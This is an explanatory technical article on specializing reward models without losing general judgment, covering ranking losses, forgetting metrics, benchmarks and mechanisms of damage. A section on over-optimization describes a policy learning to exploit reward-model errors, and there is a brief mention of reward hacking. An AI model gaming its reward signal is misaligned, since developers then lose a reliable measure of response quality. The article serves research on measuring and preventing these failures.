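# Keeping general judgment intact while specializing reward models

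## What reward models are and why they are specialized

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score meant to reflect how much people would like the response. Developers use reward models to train language models, the systems behind chatbots. Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers have it answer many prompts, score the answers with a reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Asking people to rate every answer would be slow and expensive. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that a reward model can score new outputs without further human annotation.

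The best-known reward models are general, with training data that covers chat, code, mathematics and safety. A hospital or a legal publisher may want a narrower one, and the inexpensive way to get it is to train a general reward model further on a small set of comparisons from the field. This often makes the model better at judging the specialty but worse at judging everything else.

### Learning a score from comparisons

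Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, and an annotator marks the better response. Annotators compare responses instead of grading them because people calibrate rating scales differently, as *ProMedical* (2026) notes about 1-to-5 ratings in its work on medical answers. Comparison avoids that problem, but it doesn't record how much better the chosen response was, or whether it was better on safety or on helpfulness. The labels are also judgments rather than facts. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that reasonable annotators disagree, and that some will reward a confident answer even when it is wrong.

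To turn choices into scores, most developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, describe it as still the dominant choice in open reward-model work. It treats each response as having a hidden strength, and makes the chance that one response beats another depend on the gap between their scores. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, with $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one. Then

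$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r(x,y_c)}$ gives the second form. Training looks for the weights (the model's adjustable numbers) that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the equivalent loss, which training minimizes on average over all pairs:

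$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss, or ranking loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) identifies it as ordinary logistic regression on score differences.

Suppose a model scores the preferred response 1.2 and the other response 0.2. The margin is 1.0, so the probability of the annotator's choice is $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the annotator had picked the other response, the same scores would give a probability of 0.27 and a loss of 1.31. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69, and a correct margin of 3 gives a loss of only 0.05. Training therefore adjusts the model most on pairs it ranks wrongly and very little on pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

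The loss depends only on the margin between the two responses' scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.2, and adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would not change the fit. A score of 1.2 therefore means nothing on its own, and the training gives no basis for comparing a poem's score with a tax answer's.

Developers minimize the loss by stochastic gradient descent. They repeatedly draw a small random batch of pairs, compute the loss on it, and move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers that loss. Fine-tuning is the same procedure, but it starts from weights set by earlier training and usually takes smaller steps. A plain step uses only the examples in the current batch.

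### A scoring head, or a judge that writes

Developers usually build a reward model by adding a small new layer, the scoring head, to a pretrained language model. The model processes the prompt and response together and computes a hidden state, a vector of typically thousands of numbers, at each token (a word or piece of a word). The head outputs a single number, a weighted sum of the entries in the last token's hidden state. This layer is tiny compared with the billions of weights below it, so most of what a reward model has learned about grammar, law or arithmetic is in the weights it inherited. Its performance therefore depends partly on the choice of base model. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on several bases, and in mathematics, those built on the 7-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 beat others ten times their size built on Llama.

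The alternative is a judge, a language model that evaluates responses in words. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form, in which the judge takes a question and two responses and gives a verdict, with or without written reasoning first. The simplest judge is an existing chat model with a suitable prompt. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt that tells the model to compare the two answers, disregard their order and length, explain itself briefly, and finish with A or B for the better answer or C for a tie. Order can still affect the verdict, so *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran every pair through its judges twice, with the responses swapped the second time, and averaged the results. Developers can also fine-tune a language model for judging.

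The terminology is loose. Many researchers call judges "generative reward models", while *RightDiff* (2026) reserves that name for models with special training and counts prompted judges separately. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) adds hybrids with one head for a score and another for a written critique. The two main types differ in that a reward model in the narrow sense produces a score and no longer needs to write, whereas a judge still has to produce language to evaluate a response.

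It isn't settled whether reward models or general models prompted as judges rank responses better. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark that mostly asks for the best of four responses, the leader in mid-2025 was an 8-billion-weight Skywork reward model. It averaged 84.1, while Google's far more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5 as a judge. In law, however, Huang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7, as a judge, picked the better response in 86.9% of pairs, compared with 78.1% for the best reward model. Benchmark rank can also mislead. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that the same Skywork model outscored prompted judges on RewardBench 2, but language models trained on preference data labelled with its scores performed markedly worse, so the project used a judge to label its data instead.

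### What developers do with the scores

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained writes responses, and the algorithm adjusts its weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on its language model, gives the standard objective, which is to maximize the average of $R(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. Here $R$ is the score, and the KL term measures how far the language model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement.

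Best-of-$n$ selection generates $n$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the language model. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, with 16 responses per prompt, and found that a model's benchmark average correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses it selected. Developers also use this ranking to filter training data, by sampling many responses and training on only the best. They can use the scores to evaluate finished models inexpensively as well. Cohere trained one reward model for reinforcement learning, data filtering and evaluation, which is a good reason to want its judgment to be broad.

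Reinforcement learning is the most demanding of these uses. Malik and colleagues found that results dropped sharply when the reward model's training prompts came from a different mixture than the reinforcement-learning prompts, or when the reward model was built from a different base model than the language model it was training. This happened even with reward models that scored high on benchmarks. A reward model therefore has to suit its use, and a general off-the-shelf one may not.

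### Why teams specialize

Expert fields are the most obvious case. Huang and colleagues assembled 1,331 human-verified pairs from legal tasks, from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. The Skywork model that led RewardBench 2 chose correctly in only 70.9% of them, against 50% for guessing. The researchers say this is because general preferences transfer poorly to law and good legal preference data hardly exist. Language probably plays a part too, because the benchmark is in Chinese and more than 95% of the pairs in the pool behind the Skywork models are in English. Another Skywork model, built on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, reached 78.1%. Specializing does not reliably fix the problem. When Huang and colleagues trained reward models on legal data, the gains were limited and inconsistent.

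Taste is a different reason to specialize, because general knowledge can't settle it. *Everyone Deserves a Reward* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2023), a study of customized preferences, gives the example of someone asking for the most valuable films. At a film seminar, the person wants films valued for their acting and cinematography, while at a business meeting they want those with high box-office returns. No single score can rank the two answers correctly for both settings unless the prompt reveals which one applies. A general model could in principle follow a prompt that does, and *RMGAP* (2026) tests this ability with 1,097 items, each with four responses in different styles and prompts that call for each style in turn. Specialized training is for preferences that the prompt leaves out or that a general model fails to follow even when they are included, and some of this training will deliberately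 reverse general rankings.

Reward models also have to score responses from new language models, or generators. To study this, Singh and colleagues trained judges to tell correct from incorrect solutions. They sorted nine generators into a weak group, which solved 17 to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems on a single try, and a strong group, which solved 42 to 50%. Every judge trained on weak generators' solutions was less accurate on strong generators' solutions than on weak ones. Retraining on strong generators' solutions raised accuracy on such solutions for every model and method, by up to 7.6 percentage points, which suggests that the drop wasn't only due to strong models making subtler mistakes. The size of the effect may not carry over to reward models with a scoring head, because the study used judges and spotting correct answers is a narrower task than judging preference.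 But reward models probably also need to be refreshed for new generators. Cohere, for example, trained its reward models on its most recent language-model checkpoints as development went on.

### From a general model to a specialized one

Data for narrow domains are scarce because few people are qualified to produce them, and those people are expensive. Wu notes that human feedback in general scales badly across domains. According to *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (2025), good preference data in medicine require expert annotators, and replacing them with AI feedback raises quality and compliance problems. Liu and colleagues trained the Skywork models on 26 million pairs, while *GFRIEND* (2025) used only 3,000 medical pairs for training, to imitate a realistic low-resource field.

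Three thousand pairs are too few to teach a model what a good answer is in general, so teams use them to further train a model that has already learned this. Developers start with a base language model, which can predict text and perhaps follow instructions. In the general stage, they attach the scoring head and train on broad preference data. In the specialized stage, they continue training from those weights on the narrow pairs, usually with the same ranking loss. Cheng and colleagues proposed this order for customized preferences, with fewer than 200,000 pairs in the general stage. *WorldPM* (2025) follows a similar pattern on a larger scale, fine-tuning a big preference model on human datasets of roughly 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs.

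Reward models are commonly trained in stages even when they are not being specialized. Cohere trained its reward model on about 4 million lower-quality samples and then on about 350,000 better ones, cutting the peak learning rate from $4 \times 10^{-5}$ to $3 \times 10^{-6}$. These two stages differ in data quality. In specialization, the later data also cover a narrower range of prompts and may omit some kinds entirely.

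A team specializing a reward model can try to preserve its general judgment by keeping general data in the training mix, but the team may not have those data. Privacy can prevent their release, and Cheng and colleagues designed their training sequence partly for such cases. Privacy can also keep specialized data from the maker of the general model. A hospital that cannot send the maker its patients' questions must do the specialized training itself, with whatever the maker provides. Licences can also restrict sharing. Liu and colleagues gathered pairs from more than 40 public sources, taking only those whose terms allowed it, but the same terms may not allow another organization to use the data. Often the maker publishes a model without its data. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) learned from 82,000 pairs, some open-source and some in-house. An outsider with only the weights of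 such a model could reassemble the open-source part at best.

Researchers have tried four kinds of remedy. An auxiliary language-modeling loss keeps the model predicting text while it learns to score. Replay mixes general preference pairs, either the original ones or substitutes, into the specialized stage. Anchoring penalizes the model for drifting from its earlier scores, hidden states or weights. The fourth kind protects the general weights or blends them with specialized ones. Developers train a small add-on such as a low-rank adapter, average the weights of two models, or combine a frozen general reward model with frozen specialists in fields such as mathematics and code, as *CSPF* (2026) does.

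## What counts as forgetting and how to measure it

Forgetting is a fall in performance that the specialized stage causes. The usual measure is preference accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Let $A_{\text{before}}$ be a reward model's accuracy on general pairs just before specialization, and $A_{\text{after}}$ its accuracy on the same pairs afterwards. The amount forgotten is

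$$F = A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}.$$

If a model ranks 85% of general pairs correctly before training on medical preferences and 79% afterwards, its forgetting $F$ is 6 percentage points. A negative $F$ means the medical training improved general judgment.

### Forgetting over several stages

A team may specialize a model in medicine and later in law. Continual learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with learning one task after another, has a standard measure for such sequences. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, test the model on every task after every stage. Call $R_{i,j}$ the accuracy on task $j$ after stage $i$, and $T$ the number of stages. Backward transfer is

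$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\big(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\big).$$

Each term is the final accuracy on a task minus the accuracy right after the model learned it, so forgetting gives a negative value. With one general and one specialized stage, the sum has a single term and BWT equals $-F$. Usage varies, though, and *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun et al., 2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, reserves "backward transfer" for improvements on earlier tasks.

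The accuracies below are invented, in percent.

| | General pairs | Medical pairs | Legal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the general stage | 85 | 68 | 66 |
| After the medical stage | 79 | 80 | 62 |
| After the legal stage | 76 | 75 | 78 |

Backward transfer is $\big((76-85)+(75-80)\big)/2 = -7$ points. This average combines a 9-point loss on general pairs with a 5-point loss on medical pairs. It omits the drop from 66 to 62 on legal pairs during the medical stage, because the formula counts a task only from the stage devoted to it. The general stage of a reward model already partly covers many subjects, so computing $F$ separately for each subject shows losses that the average combines or omits.

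A model can also avoid forgetting by learning little, so a figure for forgetting should be reported with the accuracy on the new specialty. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained networks on 20 successive tasks of recognizing rotated handwritten digits. When each task had its own small network, there was no forgetting, but average accuracy was only 56%. Their method reached 86%, and accuracy on earlier tasks rose by 5 points on average.

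### Abilities that were never there

A low score after specialization is evidence of forgetting only if the score was higher before. The Skywork model that chose correctly in only 70.9% of legal pairs had not gone through a legal training stage, so its weakness in law was a failure to generalize. Judges that do worse on solutions from stronger generators than on the solutions they trained on are also failing to generalize.

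Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also define forward transfer, which measures how well a model does on a task before training on it. It is the model's accuracy at that point minus the accuracy of an untrained model, which is about 50% for preference pairs. In the invented table, the model is 18 points above that level on medical pairs before the medical stage and 12 points above it on legal pairs before the legal stage. Those points are what the model could lose, so a general model that scores 50% in a category has nothing to forget there.

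### When the new group wants a different answer

In the earlier example of a request for the most valuable films, a critic and an investor would want different lists. Suppose a general model scores the critic's list higher, then reverses the order after training on investors' preferences. The reversal counts as an error under the original label, even though it is what the investors wanted.

The prompt helps decide such cases. If it includes a film seminar as context, the critic's list is the right answer regardless of who trained the model, and a reversal is forgetting. If the prompt gives no purpose, the reversal may be justified. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato likewise note that, in learning generally, one input can require different outputs in different tasks, and a description of the task removes the ambiguity.

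A single score per response can't represent some disagreements. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) treat a preference as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to another. They imagine three groups of nearly equal size and three responses, A, B and C. The first group always prefers B to A, the second A to C, and the third C to B, and everyone is otherwise indifferent. With equal groups, B beats A, A beats C, and C beats B, each two-thirds of the time. No three scores can reproduce this cycle, so every reward model gets at least one pair wrong. If the first group is slightly smaller than the others, A receives the highest score, and if it is slightly larger, B does. Specialized training with a somewhat different mix of annotators could therefore change the model's rankings without destroying anything it had learned.

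*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides test data for contested preferences. It contains 2,830 questions from different users, each with a chosen response that meets the user's stated criteria and a rejected response that avoids them. On a five-point scale, human raters gave the rejected responses 4.3 to 4.7 for general qualities such as factuality and helpfulness, but only about 1.5 for fit to the user. The best model tested, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored no higher than 75.94% in any of the three subject areas. The models did not see the users' histories, so some of their errors reflect missing information. Raters also scored the chosen responses slightly higher on general quality, which probably helped general models do better than chance.

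### Drifting scores and shrinking margins

Specialization can also shift scores without changing any ranking. Suppose a developer keeps only responses that score above 1.0 as training data. Two responses to a prompt score 1.2 and 0.2, so the developer keeps the first. If specialization lowers every score for that prompt by 0.5, the responses score 0.7 and −0.3, and the filter discards both. Preference accuracy and the choice in best-of-$n$ selection stay the same. Reinforcement learning isn't affected either, because adding a constant to every response's score changes the objective by the same amount whatever the language model writes.

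A change in the scale of the scores matters more than a change in their offset. Doubling all scores leaves the rankings intact but halves the effective penalty for moving away from the reference model, because maximizing $2R - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ is the same as maximizing $R - (\beta/2)\,\mathrm{KL}$. Both scale and offset will probably drift somewhat, since Munos and colleagues show that the best-fitting scores depend on which responses the training data contain, and specialization changes those data. To limit drift in the offset, developers can add a penalty on squared scores to the ranking loss.

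Suppose a pair keeps its order while its margin shrinks from 2 to 0.1. The accuracy is unchanged, but the Bradley–Terry probability of the correct choice falls from 0.88 to 0.52. If every margin has shrunk twentyfold, only the scale has changed, and dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation undoes it. If margins have shrunk on general pairs but not on medical ones, the model has lost some of its ability to tell good general responses from bad ones, even though $F$ is zero. That loss is best reported separately from $F$, as forgetting in margins.

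Small margins slow reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on the time a language model needs to improve by a given amount. The bound grows as $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the scores across the responses the language model is likely to write. Shrinking every margin twentyfold divides $V$ by 400 and, other things being equal, raises the bound about sevenfold.

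They also tested the idea on a language model with 2.8 billion weights, using an existing reward model as a stand-in for human preferences. They compressed the stand-in's score differences while preserving every ranking, which gave a reward model with perfect accuracy and low variance. The language model improved more slowly with this reward model than with less accurate ones, which ranked at most 66% of pairs of the language model's own responses correctly. The researchers put all scores on a common scale first, so differences in scale can't explain the result.

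### Errors that a language model exploits

Over-optimization happens while the reward model stays fixed. The language model in training, called the policy, learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates, so its scores rise while the real quality of its responses falls. Selecting responses with a reward model can have the same effect, even without training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used reward models to pick the best of up to 32 responses to programming problems. For many of the reward models, the quality of the picks fell as the number of candidates grew.

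Forgetting may give a language model more reward-model errors to exploit, but it is easy to distinguish from over-optimization. Forgetting can be detected on a fixed test set before any language model has trained on the reward model's scores, whereas over-optimization changes the language model and leaves the reward model's answers on that test set unchanged.

### What broad benchmarks contain

Measuring $F$ requires a broad set of general pairs, and most teams use a public benchmark. The first widely used one was *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). It covers chat, reasoning and safety, and includes pairs in which one response has a subtle but checkable fault, such as a bug or a false statement. Strong models now score so close together on it that it no longer distinguishes them well. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares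 11 reward models and judges, and their average scores range only from 86.7 to 93.6.

RewardBench 2 is harder, and models score about 20 points lower on it, partly because guessing is right only 25% of the time on most items. Malik and colleagues took about 70% of its 1,865 prompts from real, previously unreleased conversations with chatbots. The six categories are factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on the question) and ties. The ties category has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. Part of its score depends on whether the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. This part could reveal some changes in margins that ordinary accuracy misses, but not a change of scale, which multiplies both gaps by the same factor.

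The overall score is an unweighted average of the six categories, so it can hide large differences between them. The Skywork model that led in mid-2025 averaged 84.1, but scored 98.4 on focus and 66.3 on precise instructions. A Databricks reward model and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 80.0 and 79.5, but Gemini was about 16 points better in mathematics and 14 points worse on focus. A specialized training stage could improve one ability and weaken another by similar amounts while barely changing the average. The focus category has 495 prompts, but precise instructions has only 160. At 66% accuracy, sampling error alone gives the precise instructions score a 95% interval of about seven points either way.

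RM-Bench tests whether reward models can detect small differences in content without being misled by style. Each hard pair contains a plainly written correct response and a more elaborate wrong one. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that an older Skywork model averages 67.6, with 88.9 on easy pairs and 42.1 on hard ones, which is worse than guessing. The best Skywork model it lists averages 96.0, with 93.5 on hard pairs, so RM-Bench too has little room left to show improvement, though it can still show a loss.

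Published averages are a poor baseline, even on the same benchmark, because they may cover different items. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, uses RewardBench 2 without the ties category and sets aside 100 items from each remaining category for development.

### Does benchmark accuracy predict the trained language model?

If a specialized reward model loses five points on a benchmark, it is unclear whether a language model trained on its scores will be worse. The evidence comes from comparing different reward models, and the correlations between their benchmark scores and the performance of the language models trained on them vary widely.

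In the most controlled of these experiments, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same base, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the truth and measured how much quality a language model lost by training on one of the others. Accuracy correlated with the results at 0.75 for best-of-$n$ selection and 0.64 for reinforcement learning, but reward models of similar accuracy could still give quite different results. In reinforcement learning, accuracy within a category was also a weak predictor of results in that category, with a correlation of only 0.15 for mathematics. These figures may not apply to specialized reward models, because random label flips spread errors across all kinds of prompt, whereas specialization may concentrate them.

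Frick and colleagues tested reward models against votes from real people instead of a simulated truth. Nine reward models each ranked responses to 8,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a copy of an 8-billion-weight Llama model on each set of rankings. Visitors to the Chatbot Arena website then cast 12,190 blind votes between the resulting models. Accuracy on the researchers' own human preference dataset, part of the Preference Proxy Evaluations benchmark, correlated with the voting results at 0.77, while scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively. For example, of five reward models whose scores appear in the 2026 comparison above, Llama-3-OffsetBias had the lowest RewardBench average but produced the best language model.

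When Frick and colleagues summarized each reward model by its scores in weaker categories instead of its average score, the correlation rose to as much as 0.80. They suggest that a language model can exploit any weak area during training. If so, uneven forgetting would be worse than the average score reflects. But the evidence is weak because, with nine reward models, a measured correlation of 0.77 is compatible with true values from roughly 0.2 to 0.95.

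Malik and colleagues found that their benchmark predicted best-of-$n$ results well. They also ran reinforcement learning with 17 reward models. Low benchmark scores went with poor results, but among reward models suited to the language model, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good results. Within that range, a reward model might lose a sizable amount of accuracy without a visible change in the reinforcement learning results.

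The most recent results are also the most discouraging. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, partly because some errors do no harm. If a reward model ranks two poor responses in the wrong order but scores both below the language model's current average, training generally makes both less likely. Ignoring such errors when measuring accuracy usually raised the correlation, but not above 0.4.

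| Study | Reward models | Use of the scores | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best of 16 | 0.87 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-$n$; reinforcement learning | 0.75; 0.64 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Training on ranked responses | 0.77 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Reinforcement learning | Below 0.4 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Best of 16; reinforcement learning | 0.26; 0.37 |

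The last two rows give rank correlations, so they aren't strictly comparable with the rest. Six reward models and correlations this low are weak support for Ma and colleagues' claim that their benchmark is a faithful predictor.

Researchers also disagree about whose responses the test pairs should contain. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on other models' responses but low accuracy on the language model's own worked poorly for training it. Wen and colleagues, however, found no consistent benefit from testing on the language model's own responses. A team that plans to use reinforcement learning has reason to test on both kinds of responses.

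None of these experiments compared one reward model before and after specialization. A fall in accuracy is good evidence that best-of-$n$ selection will get worse. Reinforcement learning may also get worse, but only a trial run can show how much.

### A minimal protocol

1. **Test the model from before specialization.** Run it on the same pairs as the specialized model, with the same code and prompt format. Include pairs from the specialty, to show what the specialized stage gained.

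2. **Report every category, and count changes in both directions.** Suppose accuracy on 1,000 pairs falls from 85% to 82%. The model may have lost 30 pairs and gained none, or lost 100 and gained 70. The second case involves much more change, and the net loss is also less certain, with a standard error of about 13 pairs instead of 5.

3. **Measure margins as well as order.** Divide each model's scores by their standard deviation on one fixed set of general responses, then compare the typical margin in each category. If the scores feed a filter with a fixed threshold, check how many responses pass before and after, and reset the threshold if necessary.

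4. **Repeat the specialized stage with several random seeds.** A seed fixes chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. Three runs are a bare minimum. If $F$ varies by four points between runs, a two-point advantage for one remedy means little.

5. **Keep contested pairs apart.** Ask people from the new group to label a sample of the general pairs without seeing the original labels. Pairs on which they agree with the original annotators belong in the measurement of $F$. Where they consistently disagree and the prompt doesn't settle the matter, score the specialized model against the new group's labels and report the result separately.

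## How narrow training damages general judgment

Specialized training changes the same weights that a reward model uses to judge everything else. Researchers have proposed four ways this can damage general judgment: distorted features, conflicting gradients, shortcuts and memorization. Several may operate at once, and a fall in accuracy alone doesn't show which ones caused it. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, chat models and judges. Only a few experiments have used reward models with a scoring head.

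### Distorted features

If training changes the scoring head and the layers below it at the same time, they can become well matched on the training inputs but mismatched on other inputs.

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, study this effect in a network with two linear layers, $f(x) = v^\top B x$. The matrix $B$ turns an input $x$ into features, which correspond to hidden states, and the vector $v$ is the head. If the rows of $X$ are the training inputs and $Y$ holds their targets, the gradient of the squared error with respect to $B$ is

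$$\nabla_B = 2\,v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X.$$

If a direction $u$ is orthogonal to every training input, then $Xu = 0$, so the gradient multiplied by $u$ is zero and the features $Bu$ never change. Training therefore changes the features of inputs like those in the training data and leaves the rest as they were, but the model applies the same head to both.

Suppose the inputs are pairs of numbers, the correct output is their sum, and the model has one feature. The pretrained $B = (1, 1)$ already computes the sum. Let the head $v$ start at 0, and let the only training example be $(1, 0)$ with a target of 1. Training the head alone gives $v = 1$, which produces the correct sum for every input. Training both $B$ and the head in tiny steps keeps the difference between the squares of $B$'s first entry and $v$ constant, and ends with that entry at 1.27 and $v$ at 0.79. Their product is 1, so the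 output for the training example is correct. But the second entry of $B$ is still 1, so the output for $(0, 1)$ is 0.79 instead of 1.

Kumar and colleagues prove a lower bound on this kind of error that holds at every moment of training, so stopping early doesn't avoid it. They assume that one linear function fits all the data, that the pretrained features are close to ideal, and that the test inputs include directions the training inputs don't cover. The error arises because the head and the features change together. A randomly initialized head can send large early gradients into the pretrained layers, but the proof uses infinitely small steps, so large gradients aren't necessary for the error to occur.

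The researchers also tested the idea on image classifiers, for example by training on sketches and testing on photographs. Across ten such shifts, fine-tuning the whole network averaged 59.3% accuracy on the unfamiliar images, while training only the head averaged 66.2%. Training the head first and then the whole network averaged 68.9%, as the theory suggests. Direct measurements of the features fit the theory less well. In one animal dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of unfamiliar images almost as far as those of familiar ones (0.0167 against 0.0188).

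Specialization usually starts from a head that the general stage has already trained. The lower bound depends on how far the starting head $v_0$ is from the ideal head $v_\star$, through the quantity

$$\varphi^2 = \big|(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2\big|.$$

When the two heads coincide, $\varphi$ is zero and the bound no longer implies any error. Kumar and colleagues also prove that if the features are perfect and the head is trained alone first, fine-tuning the whole network does no damage outside the training data. So if the narrow pairs follow the same standards as the general ones, the theory gives little reason to expect distortion. Replacing the general head with a new one recreates the original distortion problem.

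The protection is weaker when the new data require different scores. In the small example, suppose the perfect model is trained on a new target for $(1, 0)$, which changes from 1 to 2. Training both layers raises the output for $(0, 1)$ from 1 to 1.41, although the new data don't include that input. Training only the head would raise it to 2, so freezing the lower layers doesn't always prevent this damage. The ranking loss is a further complication because it never reaches zero, so training keeps widening margins that are already correct.

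In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) compared frozen and trained layers in reward models with 2 billion weights. With 8,000 training pairs, the model with frozen layers scored 68.8% on HHH-Alignment, an out-of-distribution test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the model with trained layers scored 65.1%. The two were level on a second out-of-distribution test. With 40,000 pairs, the model with trained layers was ahead on both tests, and with 400,000 it led by 7 points on HHH-Alignment. Distortion may therefore matter mostly for small datasets, which specialists tend to have. But freezing the layers helped on only one of the two tests, and these models started with new heads.

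### Conflicting gradients

Gradient conflict doesn't require a new head. Let $g_{\text{old}}$ and $g_{\text{new}}$ be the gradients of the loss on general and on specialized pairs. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the specialized pairs changes the general loss by approximately

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}.$$

The inner product on the right multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. If the sum is negative, the step that lowers the loss on the new pairs raises it on the old ones.

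For the ranking loss, the same calculation shows what happens to a margin. Write $m$ for the margin of a pair and $p = \sigma(m)$ for the probability the model gives to the annotator's choice. The gradient of the pair's loss is $-(1-p)\nabla m$, so a step on a new pair changes an old pair's margin by

$$\Delta m_{\text{old}} \approx \eta\,(1 - p_{\text{new}})\; \nabla m_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla m_{\text{new}}.$$

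New pairs that the model ranks wrongly have a small $p_{\text{new}}$ and so cause the largest changes. An old pair with a wide margin can still lose some of it, but takes longer to reverse. If margins fall by a total of 0.5, a pair whose margin was 0.3 reverses, but not one whose margin was 3. General accuracy can therefore hold steady for a while as margins shrink.

The best evidence for this mechanism comes from question answering. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained five language models on questions they had answered wrongly, then retested them on questions they had answered correctly. Among the correct answers whose gradients conflicted with the new training, they compared the most conflicting third with the least conflicting third. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights forgot 36.0% of the most conflicting answers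 and 0.9% of the least conflicting. The pattern held in most of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, though in one the two groups differed by less than two percentage points.

They also tried freezing each weight whose own contribution to the inner product was negative. Ordinary training had made the Qwen model forget 193 MMLU questions. With the conflicting weights frozen, it forgot none and learned more new answers than with ordinary training. This is good evidence that conflict causes forgetting, at least in this setting, but the method needs the old questions to compute the conflict.

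*A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) finds that new training tends to affect weights that earlier tasks use. It breaks each weight matrix into directions, ranks them by how strongly the matrix amplifies them, and measures the gradient of a new task before any training on that task. In 71 of 72 matrices in GPT-2, an early language model, the gradient was unusually strong in the parts involving the most amplified directions. Earlier learning may well depend heavily on those directions.

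Conflicting gradients can't fully explain forgetting, because general training also contains pairs whose gradients conflict. *Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning with Dynamic Gradient Guidance* (2025) attributes forgetting to the absence of the gradient from the old data. Training on the old and new data together sums their gradients, so each step is a compromise, whereas specialized training uses only the new gradient. Replay adds back an estimate of the missing gradient, while gradient projection removes the conflicting part of each new step.

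The inner product also describes only one small step. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) varies the conflict between two tasks in small simulated circuits, from identical tasks to ones with opposite targets. Forgetting grows with the conflict, but the paper treats gradient overlap as a local diagnostic because the gradients change during training. A specialty that reverses general preferences is at the opposite-targets end of this range, and the harm then depends on how far the reversal spreads to other prompts.

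### Shortcuts

A reward model can lower its ranking loss by using any feature that separates chosen from rejected responses, even if the feature is unrelated to quality. Suppose doctors wrote the chosen responses in a medical dataset and a weak language model wrote the rejected ones. The chosen responses may be longer, more cautious and full of clinical terms, and the reward model can fit the pairs using those features alone. Broad data contain many counterexamples, such as short answers that beat long ones, but narrow data may contain almost none.

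If training on medical pairs adds 0.01 to a response's score for every word, a correct general answer that used to lead a wrong one by 0.5 will trail it by 0.3 when the wrong answer is 80 words longer. Medical test pairs from the same source won't reveal the problem, because the better answers in them also tend to be longer.

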